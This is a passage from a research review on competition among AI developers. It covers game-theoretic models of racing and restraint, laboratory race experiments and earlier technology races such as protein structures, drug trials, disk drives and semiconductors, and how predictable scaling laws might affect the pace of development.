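Suppose α is 20 per cent a year, β is 10 per cent, r is 15 per cent, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Profits then grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 5 per cent if both pace, so pacing pays more if the annual rate of disaster exceeds 5 per cent.

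| Rate of disaster while racing | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 7% a year | 10 | 8.3 | Either |
| 12% a year | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

If firms can see each other's progress immediately, pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same 5 per cent rate of disaster. Racing also remains an equilibrium until the rate exceeds (1 − g)α, or 10 per cent. If its rival will race regardless, the rival's progress will reduce a leader's profit whether or not the leader slows down. By slowing down alone, the leader therefore gives up the full growth its own progress would bring. This is more than it would give up if both firms slowed down, so it takes a higher rate of disaster to make slowing down worthwhile.

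Between 5 and 10 per cent, both firms prefer pacing but can keep racing anyway. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down and lets its rival catch up, although it expects the rival to keep racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of top speed, the two boundaries would fall to 2 and 4 per cent, because racing would bring less extra growth.

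Hidden progress makes the condition for pacing stricter. Developers often have stronger models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag before a new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates risk. A developer that cheats can build a lead during the lag, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing.

In the example, with a 6 per cent rate of disaster, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than about 2.1 years. The limit rises to 4.7 years at 7 per cent, and at 10 per cent or more firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag. A one-year lag raises the minimum rate of disaster that supports pacing from 5 to about 5.5 per cent. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a shorter lag never undermines pacing here, because neither firm suspects that the other would keep racing whatever it saw.

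### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

These models show when restraint can be stable, but not how much rivalry speeds up development. Gan estimates this for the scenario in which three AI companies race through the takeoff period in 18 months, by calculating how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative danger before a company will accept the delay.

Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, the companies would accept the month's delay if it reduced the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which just compensates them for receiving their profits later. A racing company requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again reflects the later profits, 0.5 arises because each company considers only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 come from the contest to win the market.

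Gan then removes each cause of racing separately:

| Case | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it creates, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not help a company win the market | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

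The last figure falls to about 4 per cent if companies devote a quarter of their compute to safety instead of a twentieth.

No single figure measures the contest's effect on risk, because the contest and companies' failure to count all the danger they create reinforce each other. Removing the contest alone closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If companies already counted all the danger, removing the contest would close only 39 per cent of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent, but it falls to 44 per cent if full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 75.

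The contest's contribution is also a residual, so it would include any speed that really came from companies underestimating the danger.

Companies would not keep to the common rule without outside enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again. They could not punish a breach themselves, because each company in this model chooses one research share for the whole period. If only one company adopted the slow pace, its rivals would cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall only to 57 per cent. The companies would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published every finding immediately, because none could then get ahead.

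*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that can monitor a pause and respond to cheating. An agreement can last as long as each country's gain from cooperating is at least as large as its cost for the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance. But both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, which shortens the time a cheating follower would need to catch the leader from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months two years later.

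In Gan's example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months, until the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months and monitoring becomes too expensive. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents one altogether. The problem is harder when rivals have equal compute, because a follower six months behind could then catch up in 4.4 months even at the start.

### Why Tan's states race anyway

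In most of these models, a greater shared danger makes restraint easier to sustain. But in Tan's model it does not affect when states deploy AGI, mainly because Tan assumes that a rival will deploy anyway. It also does not affect a country's decision in Abraham and colleagues' model when that country expects its rival to accelerate. Danger deters a country only if the country's own restraint makes its rival's restraint more likely or reduces the danger by itself.

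Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model are still deciding whether to start a race. But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the firms in *Racing to Ruin* are already racing when they stop. Each stops because it expects the other to follow. When they lose that trust, they race to disaster, as Tan's states do.

The payoffs also differ. A firm that stops in Fudenberg and Koh's models keeps earning from its existing technology, so it has something to protect. A state that comes second in Tan's race loses everything even if the winner's system is safe. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. A more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive in such a standoff.

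### What a predictable scaling curve would change

These models vary what rivals can observe, how much they trust each other and how dangerous the technology is. Several also include a measure of how strongly the market or the race rewards a lead, which is close to decisiveness. None varies how accurately a developer can forecast the returns to development, so any implications for scaling laws have to be inferred.

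A known scaling curve could help rivals detect cheating. They could estimate a model's strength from its developer's compute instead of waiting for its release, which would shorten the detection lag in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The curve could also prevent false alarms like those in Green and Porter's cartel. If a rival released an unexpectedly strong model, others could better judge whether it had broken a limit on compute or been lucky, unless it had secretly found a more efficient way to train. But when trust is low, faster detection could undermine an agreement to stop together, as it did for the firms whose trust was 8 per cent.

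A scaling curve could also give rivals a common point at which to stop. Two developers who prefer restraint still have to agree on when to stop, and a level of loss or compute that both can forecast is easier to plan around than a vague promise to stop when models become dangerous. But the right stopping point depends on how dangerous the models are, which a scaling law does not measure, so developers could agree on when they would reach a limit and still disagree about whether they needed to stop there.

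The same curve could make cheating more rewarding. If it reduced the role of luck, so that the slower country in Abraham and colleagues' model had a 10 per cent chance of being first instead of 30, the gain from accelerating alone would double from 16 to 32. With c at 25, the coordination game would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's model of the three companies, doubling the advantage of arriving early raises the share of compute used for research from 50 to 95 per cent and the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 81 per cent. Halving the advantage lowers the share to 8 per cent and the risk to 49 per cent.

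Forecasts can also lead a developer to break an agreement it would otherwise keep, or to delay a breach it would otherwise commit at once. Suppose a secret training run has an even chance of gaining a developer 20 or nothing, and the developer would lose 15 from the agreement's collapse. Without a forecast, the run is worth 10 on average, less than the loss, so the developer keeps its promise. If small pilot runs reveal the result in advance, it cheats as soon as they predict success. If the loss were only 8, the developer would cheat at once without a forecast, but with pilot runs it would wait until they predicted success.

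Being able to predict when the race will end can likewise help or hinder restraint. Abraham and colleagues note that if countries in a prisoner's dilemma know which round will be the last, they will accelerate in that round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round. A scaling curve that let both countries forecast the arrival of AGI could have this effect. In the coordination game, however, a country would hold back even in the last round if its rival did, so a known end would do no harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, reasoning backwards from a known point stops the race, because a firm that reaches the ceiling would rather stop than continue alone.

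## Laboratory experiments on races and preemption

The models so far assume that rivals work out their best strategy and follow it. Experimenters can put people in the same situations, pay them according to how well they do, and change one condition at a time.

### Waiting alone and waiting among rivals

In theory, a lone investor waits longer when waiting is more valuable, and fear of being second removes much of that delay. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) tested both predictions with 72 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

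Participants watched the value of an investment change on a screen. It started at 50 points and rose or fell by 3 per cent five times a second, with rises slightly more common. Each had a private cost of investing, drawn at random between 50 and 80, and could invest at any moment to earn the current value minus that cost. Waiting might bring a higher value, but the opportunity could also vanish. They played ten rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three in which only the first to invest earned anything, and then ten more alone. The group rounds produced 600 three-person markets.

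For half the participants, the opportunity lasted 29 seconds on average. For the other half, it grew in value more slowly but lasted 67 seconds, which made waiting worth more overall. In theory, a lone investor with a cost of 60 should wait until the value reaches 90 points in the first setting and 108 in the second. With two rivals, the same investor should invest at about 66 in either setting.

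Lone participants responded to the value of waiting, though most invested sooner than was optimal in theory. Their median investment came at about 80 points in the 29-second setting and 87 in the 67-second setting. With rivals, the median was 66 or 67 in both settings, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant. In the version published in 2010, Anderson and colleagues call investment under competition "quite insensitive" to how the value changes.

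This experiment is the closest direct test of whether predictability still matters when there are rivals. Waiting is worth less to an investor when a forecast leaves less to learn, and the experiment compares how much a change in the value of waiting matters with and without competition. Every movement was 3 per cent in both settings, so the experiment did not vary volatility. In the theory, however, growth, volatility and the risk of expiry affect the investor only through β, the same quantity that sets the lone investor's trigger in Mason and Weeds's model. Making the 29-second opportunity about 70 per cent more volatile would have changed β by as much as switching to the 67-second one did. If people respond to volatility as they respond to growth and expiry, a better forecast would lead a lone developer to invest sooner but make little difference to developers who already fear being beaten.

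That conclusion applies when one of three rivals wins the entire prize. AI developers in second and third place still earn revenue, so their situation is probably closer to Mason and Weeds's model, in which volatility does affect when the leader invests.

Competition also changed how people behaved after it ended. In the 67-second setting, participants playing alone invested at an average of 96 points before the competitive group rounds and 79 after them. Anderson and colleagues attribute the drop to those rounds. In the 29-second setting, the average hardly changed.

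Experience in the group rounds led participants to invest earlier. They began by investing at about 7 or 8 points above their cost, and this margin shrank over the rounds in both settings. After losing to a rival, a participant cut the margin in the next round by about 40 per cent of the missed profit. Participants who had won by investing earlier than necessary did not raise theirs by a statistically significant amount. These responses explain only about 5 per cent of the variation in how margins changed. Still, a developer that notices lost races more than premature investments would also drift towards investing earlier.

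### Luck and spending

Contest theory predicts that equal rivals spend more when luck matters less. *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2012) tested this with 108 undergraduates at Chapman University in California. Two players bid against each other in up to three rounds, and the first to win two rounds took a prize of 100 francs, the experiment's currency. Both paid their bids whether they won or lost. Each round was decided by the contest formula from the one-shot models, with decisiveness m set at 1 or 0.4. Some participants also competed for 25 francs in every round. Each participant played 20 contests against changing opponents.

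| Decisiveness and prizes | Predicted spending per player | Actual spending per player | Both players' actual spending as a share of the prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, with round prizes | 50.5 | 76.3 | 95% |
| m = 0.4, with round prizes | 21.3 | 58.2 | 72% |
| m = 1, no round prizes | 32.0 | 60.8 | 122% |

The first two rows show that more luck reduced spending, as the theory predicts, but by 24 per cent instead of 58. The effect was smaller than predicted mainly because people spent far too much even when luck dominated. In the last row, each pair spent about 122 francs to win 100, so the average player would have done better by bidding nothing. Overspending declined with practice but was still significant in the last five contests.

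Mago and colleagues list several possible causes, including mistakes, misjudged odds, a wish to beat the other player and the pleasure of winning. None of these depends on a decisive contest. If AI companies have similar motives, they would continue part of their spending however unpredictable progress became, and more predictable progress would increase spending by less than the formula implies.

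### Do followers give up?

Several of the dynamic models predict that a trailing firm quits as soon as it is clearly behind. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested this prediction on 94 participants in Montreal, who played 470 two-person races. The game closely follows the step-by-step race of Fudenberg and colleagues. In each round, a player could do nothing, take one step for 0.2 points or take two steps for 0.8, and the first to reach step 16 won 20 points. The game added a spillover that moved both players an extra step whenever both invested.

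Even with the spillover, the theory still has level players sprint, a follower two or more steps behind quit, and its rival walk to the finish. On a scale from 0 to 2, average effort in the longer races was 1.65 for level players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. That is the predicted order, but followers were far from giving up:

| Steps behind | Invested nothing | Took one step | Took two steps |
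|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Followers did not reliably stop investing until they were five or more steps behind, when they invested nothing 94 per cent of the time. Leaders sprinted too, in 73 per cent of rounds when they were two steps ahead. Most of the chasing achieved little, because players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of their races.

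The theory predicts no waste when one player starts two steps ahead, but these pairs lost 20 per cent of the best joint payoff in long races and 10 per cent in short ones. Pairs who started level lost 27 per cent in long races and 14 per cent in short ones. This was somewhat less than predicted, because one player often pulled ahead and the race then became less intense. Behaviour moved closer to the theory in the second half of each session, so inexperience probably explains some of the trailing players' efforts to catch up.

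An earlier experiment fits the theory less well. *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model in which luck affects each stage. Tied players invested more near the end, as predicted, but investment rose with progress in general, which the model does not explain. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race did not settle into a monopoly as the gap widened. According to Mago and colleagues, players had to win ten rounds on a limited budget, so saving for later rounds may have obscured how they responded to being ahead or behind.

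The contests of Mago and colleagues had no such limit, and the player who was behind also competed harder than expected. With m at 1 and no round prizes, the loser of the first round was expected to spend only a third as much in the second round as the winner of the first. Losers spent 28 francs, about three-quarters of the 37 that winners spent.

These results weaken the argument that revealing a lead will end a race. A follower who can see a gap may still try to close it unless the gap is large, and in the meantime the leader spends heavily to protect its position. If AI developers are a few months apart, public evidence of who is ahead might therefore increase their spending for some time before any of them withdraws.

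Players who are level in a race may be more willing to cooperate at first. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose their research investment jointly. Those who started level were more likely to do so than those who started apart, but they stopped as they neared the finish. Being able to forecast when a race will end therefore risks undermining cooperation as the end approaches, although in this experiment cooperation survived the early rounds.

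### Showing rivals the score

Participants in the races above could always see each other's progress. *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) compared contests with and without that information. In each period, a player could pay for a random draw that represented the quality of a new invention, and the player with the best draw at the end won the prize. Some players saw only their own best draw, while others also saw the best draw so far in the contest.

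A public score affects leaders and followers differently. Suppose the prize is 100, each draw of a new score costs 10 and one period remains. The leader already holds the best score, so drawing again is worthwhile only if the follower will also draw and a new draw has at least a 45 per cent chance of beating that score. If the leader stops, the follower gains by drawing whenever the chance of overtaking is above 10 per cent. If the leading score is so high that the chance is below 10 per cent, neither should pay for another draw.

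Participants broadly behaved this way. Followers searched more than leaders, and both searched less as the leading score rose. The theory predicts that in a short contest with a fixed end, a public leaderboard can lower both the number of draws and the quality of the winning invention, and the experiment largely supported this prediction. In a longer contest, the theory predicts that a leaderboard raises the quality of the winning invention.

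Online competitions provide contrary evidence. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) combined a model estimated from prediction contests with experiments in student competitions. According to Hudja and colleagues, a leaderboard increased both the number of entries and the quality of the winner in the paper's simulations. Disclosure can therefore raise or lower effort, depending partly on how much time followers have to catch up.

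The effect also depends on whether competitors know that the invention is possible. Hudja and colleagues cite an experiment by Deck and Kimbrough (2017) in which competitors did not know this, and hiding rivals' results led to more innovation. In that setting, news that nobody had succeeded could only discourage people. If a scaling law had already shown that a method works, such news would be much less discouraging, so hiding it would matter less.

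### An AI race with unsafe shortcuts

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let people recruited online gain speed by taking less care, which the participants described above could not do. Each person played a company racing one other company. Choosing Safe moved a company one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead when the race ended won 100 points, or both got 50 if they tied.

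Unsafe choices created a risk for a winner or tied player of losing everything earned in the race. This risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither:

- Participants would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both cases.
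- Participants' general attitude to risk, which a separate choice between gambles measured, would predict their Unsafe choices. It did not.

They added the 10 per cent condition later, after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Participants in this condition chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This was significantly more in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups were not well matched, since South Africans made up about two-thirds of the 10 per cent group and under a quarter of the 60 per cent group.

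The payoffs help explain why Unsafe choices were common at every level of risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win outright and expect to earn about 99, even with the maximum risk at 90 per cent. If both always chose Unsafe at that maximum, each would expect only about 7. With the maximum at 10 per cent, each would expect 61, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

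The remaining findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest is that participants appeared to copy each other. In one regression, an opponent's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next round. The preregistered form of the analysis allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe choices than others. In that form, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may reflect similar players being paired.

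The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title implies. Among pairs who had both just chosen Safe, players further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was barely significant in one full regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. These results are hard to interpret partly because choosing Unsafe helps a player get ahead, so habitually unsafe players tend to be in the lead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the links between position and choice as cause and effect.

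Every participant had a rival and could see that rival's choices and progress, so the experiment does not show how much risk people would take alone or with less information. It also does not show whether people would slow down together if they shared the risk, because a player who caused a setback lost only their own earnings. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, a disaster ruins every competitor.

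### From participants to companies

The amounts at stake were small. Participants earned an average of about 20 US dollars in the studies by Anderson and colleagues and Mago and colleagues, and 29 Canadian dollars in Montreal. The online participants received £2 and a bonus of at most £5. In the Montreal races, a follower who sprinted instead of quitting paid only 20 cents more per round to stay involved in the game. A company that must raise billions to stay in a race has far stronger reasons to withdraw, and its investors can refuse to fund it. The gap at which students give up is therefore a poor guide to the gap at which an AI developer would.

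The software in the preemption experiment also did not let participants invest at a loss, so the experiment left out the main danger of investing too early. Its results can show that rivalry makes people invest sooner, but not that it makes them build something that never repays its cost.

Participants also had more chance to learn from repetition than AI developers do. They repeated the same task between 10 and 45 times in an hour or two, under rules the experimenters had explained, and in the spending and patent-race experiments their behaviour moved closer to the theory as they went on. AI developers make a few very large commitments over several years and never repeat the same race, but they do employ specialists to analyse each decision.

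The experiments are more useful for checking the direction of an effect. When people who face exactly the payoffs in a model respond as it predicts, the incentive is strong enough to work without boards, investors or national rivalry. Participants responded as predicted to rivalry in their timing and to decisiveness in their spending. The experiments did not support the prediction that followers quit at a small gap, so a theory of AI competition that relies on it needs other evidence.

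None of these experiments gave one group of rivals an accurate forecast of the prize and withheld it from another. Such a comparison would most directly test whether knowing the returns in advance starts a race. Varying the cost of entry as well would show whether the forecast draws in competitors who would otherwise have stayed out.

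## Evidence from earlier technology races

Scientists and companies have raced before for rewards they could partly foresee. Unlike participants in laboratory experiments, they had their careers and budgets at stake. But they weren't randomly assigned to conditions, so it is harder to tell what caused their behaviour.

### Rushing the most promising proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records dates and scores the technical quality of each structure. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to test whether scientists rush their work on the proteins that look most valuable.

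In their model, two teams may be working on the same protein, and neither can see the other's progress. Working for longer improves the result but gives the rival more time to publish first. Suppose the second team to finish receives a share s of the credit the first would get. Each team then stops after m years, when

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(1 − s) / (2Δ × (1 − g(1 − s)/2))

Q is the quality of the work, so the left side is the proportional gain from working a little longer. On the right, r is the discount rate, g is the chance that a rival is working on the protein, and Δ is the largest possible gap between the teams' starting dates.

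The protein's value does not appear in the equation because a more valuable protein raises the rewards for careful work and for finishing first in the same proportion. Value alone therefore gives no reason to hurry, but it attracts rivals, which raises g.

Suppose quality reaches 1 − e^(−m) of its maximum after m years of work, the discount rate is 10 per cent, and a rival could start up to a year earlier or later. A team that is sure it has no rival works for 2.4 years and reaches 91 per cent of the maximum. A team that is sure it has a rival works for about 1.7 years and reaches 83 per cent if second place earns 80 per cent of the credit. If second place earns nothing, that team stops after about eight months, at 48 per cent.

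Hill and Stein measured foreseeable value by predicting each structure's citation rank over its first three years. They used only facts that scientists could know in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explain about 18 per cent of the variation in actual rank, so the rewards were only partly foreseeable.

They then compared proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted value, using about 16,000 structures from university and industry laboratories. Each was the first published structure of its protein. The more valuable proteins differed in three ways:

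- They were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race between teams, compared with a base of about 6 per cent.
- Scientists completed the measured part of the work, from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, about two and a half months sooner, a reduction of 11 per cent.
- The quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Differences in how hard the proteins are to study seem to explain little of the quality gap, since controlling for the proteins' size and complexity reduced it by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded structural-genomics groups, which aimed to map a wide range of proteins and published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. The quality of these groups' work fell much less steeply as predicted value rose. Subtracting their decline leaves a quality gap of about 0.4 standard deviations.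 Hill and Stein regard this as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition, because these groups may have felt some competition too.

They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a project destined for a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a mid-ranking journal. Respondents expected to finish in 11 months if they were told that a rival was very likely, and in 17 months if they were told that one was unlikely. However, those told that a rival was very likely planned only slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4 per cent lower on that measure.

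Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually had to repeat the whole experiment at a cost of roughly $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971. This is overinvestment from a social standpoint, because one careful attempt would have cost less than a rushed attempt followed by a second. AI developers can sometimes repair a rushed model in the same way, but they could not undo a catastrophe.

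Scientists rushed even though those who lost the race missed only part of the reward. Hill and Stein (2025) found in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, that teams beaten to publication received 21 per cent fewer citations. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the consequences are "catastrophic when they're probably not". AI developers who overestimate what they would lose by coming second would have the same reason to rush.

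### What the proteins show about predictability

Hill and Stein compared larger foreseeable rewards with smaller ones. A more direct test of predictability would compare rewards that were easy to foresee with ones that were hard to foresee.

Hill and Stein argue that predictability is necessary for this pattern, because scientists will crowd into the most valuable projects only if they agree on which those are and can forecast their value accurately. They expect this more in fields with a well-defined map of unsolved problems than in searches for new lines of inquiry. When they extended the survey to 8,237 researchers in ten fields, respondents in every field thought a more promising project was more likely to have a rival, and the effect was largest in structural biology. That fits their argument, although the fields differ in many other ways.

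The mechanism resembles the contest with an entry cost, in which a forecast started a race by leading a second firm to enter. However, a team that chooses one protein has less time for others, so crowding around valuable proteins does not show that total effort rose. AI developers have fewer separate targets, so they are more likely to compete directly if they all conclude that a larger general-purpose model is the best investment.

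The data also end in 2018. From July 2021, the AI system AlphaFold gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*), so the same races may no longer take place.

### Whether drug companies match their rivals' spending

When rivals increase their research budgets together, they may be reacting to each other or to the same scientific opportunity. Cockburn and Henderson tried to separate these explanations in *Racing to Invest?* (1994), using internal data on individual research programmes at ten large drug companies.

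Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between drug companies' research investments after allowing for outside events that affected them all. If each company had been responding to its rivals' spending, their investments should have moved together more closely. Cockburn and Henderson also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research was going well, whereas in a winner-takes-all race a rival's success would leave less to discover. The companies seemed to learn from each other's results.

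This is evidence against the most wasteful kind of race in that industry, but not against all strategic behaviour. Cockburn and Henderson point out that rivals who respond to each other can have many different spending patterns. They also could not tell whether the industry spent more than was best for society, because they had no measure of what the discoveries were worth to the public.

The same problem arises with AI developers, who may all be responding to the same scaling law. Rising budgets alone therefore cannot show that they are racing.

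### How companies react when a rival fails

When a rival's drug fails, a company has one fewer competitor but may also have reason to doubt its own drug. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured which effect is stronger using 10,639 projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Each project was one drug for one disease, and phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger compared projects in the six months after a rival's failure with projects of the same age and for the same disease that had no such news.

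| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies abandoned their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological target | +109% |
| Different disease, same biological target | +17% |
| Same disease, different biological target | No significant change |

The failure of a very similar drug raised the share of projects that companies abandoned each quarter from about 1.2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. Learning that a method might not work outweighed the advantage of having one fewer competitor. Krieger calculates that without such learning, phase II projects would have run for 3.7 per cent more quarters in total, tying up over two billion dollars that companies could use elsewhere.

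Similar drugs might also fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger ran several checks for this and concluded that it does not explain the results.

The chance to learn from rivals may also encourage companies to invest in the first place. At any given age, projects with many rivals using the same target were about 24 per cent more likely to be abandoned. Krieger interprets this as a sign that companies start weaker projects when they expect an early warning from rivals' trials. If so, shared information could encourage more companies to enter while helping them leave sooner.

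Two other results suggest how companies might act when they have less to learn. Companies with projects in phase III, the final stage of testing, did not react to failures in phase II. They had already resolved much of the uncertainty about their own drugs, though they may also have had little to learn from earlier-stage trials. In markets with few competitors, companies were more likely to continue after a rival's drug with a different target failed. They learned little about their own method from that failure, but could expect a larger share of the market.

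Scaling laws would probably make AI developers behave more like these two groups. If a developer can use small training runs to predict the results of a larger one, a rival's disappointing model gives it less reason to doubt its own plans. If the rival withdrew, the developer would still have more potential customers. Predictable returns could therefore remove one reason companies stop, which is seeing someone else fail. The effect would be weaker for new training methods, whose results are harder to forecast.

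Forecasts may also affect how companies choose which research to pay for. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) found that drug companies favour candidates similar to existing drugs, because they can judge those candidates' chances of success more accurately. Novel candidates more often inspire successful drugs later, but much of that benefit goes to other companies. By analogy, a reliable scaling law could draw money towards larger versions of a known design. This would put more developers in direct competition even if their total research spending stayed the same.

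### Disk-drive makers that fell behind

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that makers of computer disk drives tended to innovate more when they were behind the leader. The result held after Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, access to finance and firms entering or leaving the industry. In several models of races over time, by contrast, a firm gives up once it is clearly behind.

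Lerner relates this to a theory by the economist Jennifer Reinganum. Suppose the leader earns 40 a year, a follower earns 10, and whichever firm introduces a better drive will earn 50. The leader gains only 10 by replacing its own product, while the follower gains 40. If developing the better drive may take years no matter what the firms do, the leader has less reason to hurry because it keeps earning 40 in the meantime.

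That reasoning depends on innovation being uncertain. Suppose instead that the firm willing to spend more is sure to get the new drive at once, and that the leader's income would fall to 5 if the follower got it. The leader would then pay up to 45 to get the drive first, and the follower up to 40. Greater predictability could therefore give the leader the stronger incentive to invest, reversing the pattern Lerner found.

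Followers' tendency to innovate more was weaker where there were many entrants and where firms made drives for their own computers. Firms have less reason to react to particular rivals in those conditions, which supports the view that strategy played a part. This difference would be less expected if followers innovated more only because catching up is easy.

Timing may instead explain part of this pattern, because a company that has just launched the best drive may not have another ready the next year, even if it is working as hard as before. Chance also affected who led. Over the industry's history, the firms just behind the leader were more likely than the leader to advance the next year, and laggards survived longer than they would have in a winner-takes-all race.

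Storage density rose for decades, so companies could expect drives to keep improving without knowing who would make the best ones. AI developers may be in a similar position if scaling laws make overall progress predictable but new methods still change the ranking of the leading firms.

*Is AI like disk drives*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether trailing AI developers might also innovate more, which would keep the race close. One reply suggests treating small gaps as a neck-and-neck race and large ones as closer to a monopoly, but acknowledges that nobody knows where the boundary lies. Players in the Montreal experiment behaved roughly this way.

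### A published timetable in semiconductors

The semiconductor industry came closest to sharing a forecast of its own progress. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most cost-effective chip was doubling roughly every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. This trend, known as Moore's law, described the whole industry and could not predict whether an individual company's next factory would be profitable.

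In the early 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a roadmap based on this trend, and companies in Asia and Europe joined later in the decade. Experts from competing chipmakers, suppliers and universities set out what chips would require up to 15 years ahead and marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve.

The roadmap helped the industry coordinate because chipmakers depend on many suppliers. A new generation of chips may need new printing machines, materials and testing equipment, and each is of little use until the others are ready. A supplier that finishes two years early has to wait for customers, while one that finishes late delays everyone else. A common timetable lets each supplier invest with more confidence that the others will be ready.

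Chipmakers could see from the same timetable what their rivals were likely to offer and when. Moore came to describe his law as partly self-fulfilling, because companies believed they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. In the late 1990s, new generations of chips arrived about every two years, rather than the three the roadmap had assumed. Chipmakers may have been trying to beat the published dates, but fast-growing demand for computers and improvements in manufacturing could also explain the faster pace. There was no comparable chip industry without a roadmap, so this history cannot show how much difference the roadmap made.

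The roadmap probably helped to coordinate suppliers, and it may also have intensified competition between chipmakers. Both effects could occur together because suppliers of different equipment depend on each other's success, while chipmakers compete for customers. Scaling laws could affect AI in the same way. They give chip designers, data-centre builders and power companies a reason to prepare for larger training runs, but each AI developer can also infer from them that its rivals can plan such runs.

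Many chipmakers dropped out of the race even though progress was predictable. As factories became more expensive, the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from about two dozen in the early 2000s to three by around 2020. A company could know what the next generation of chips required and still not expect enough sales to pay for the factory.

The roadmap also shows rivals agreeing publicly on the pace of a technology, but companies were free to beat its target dates. A company that did so could win customers, and the roadmap imposed no penalty. AI developers who wanted to use a shared forecast to hold back would each have to treat it as a limit and resist the incentive to go faster.

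## What AI developers can forecast and how they have invested

Chipmakers shared a roadmap but still could not tell whether a new factory would pay for itself. AI developers face a similar gap between technical and commercial forecasts. Spending on compute pays off only if it lowers a model's loss, the lower loss makes the model more capable, customers pay for the extra capability, and the advantage lasts long enough to recover the cost. Developers can forecast some of these steps far better than others.

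### From compute to loss

Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their 2020 scaling law that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and used about the same compute, yet it did better on most tests. Developers had been relying on a smooth scaling curve and building models that were too large for the compute they used. A scaling law forecasts the results of one training recipe, and the forecast can be accurate even when developers have missed a better recipe.

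Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a later fit of Hoffmann's law:

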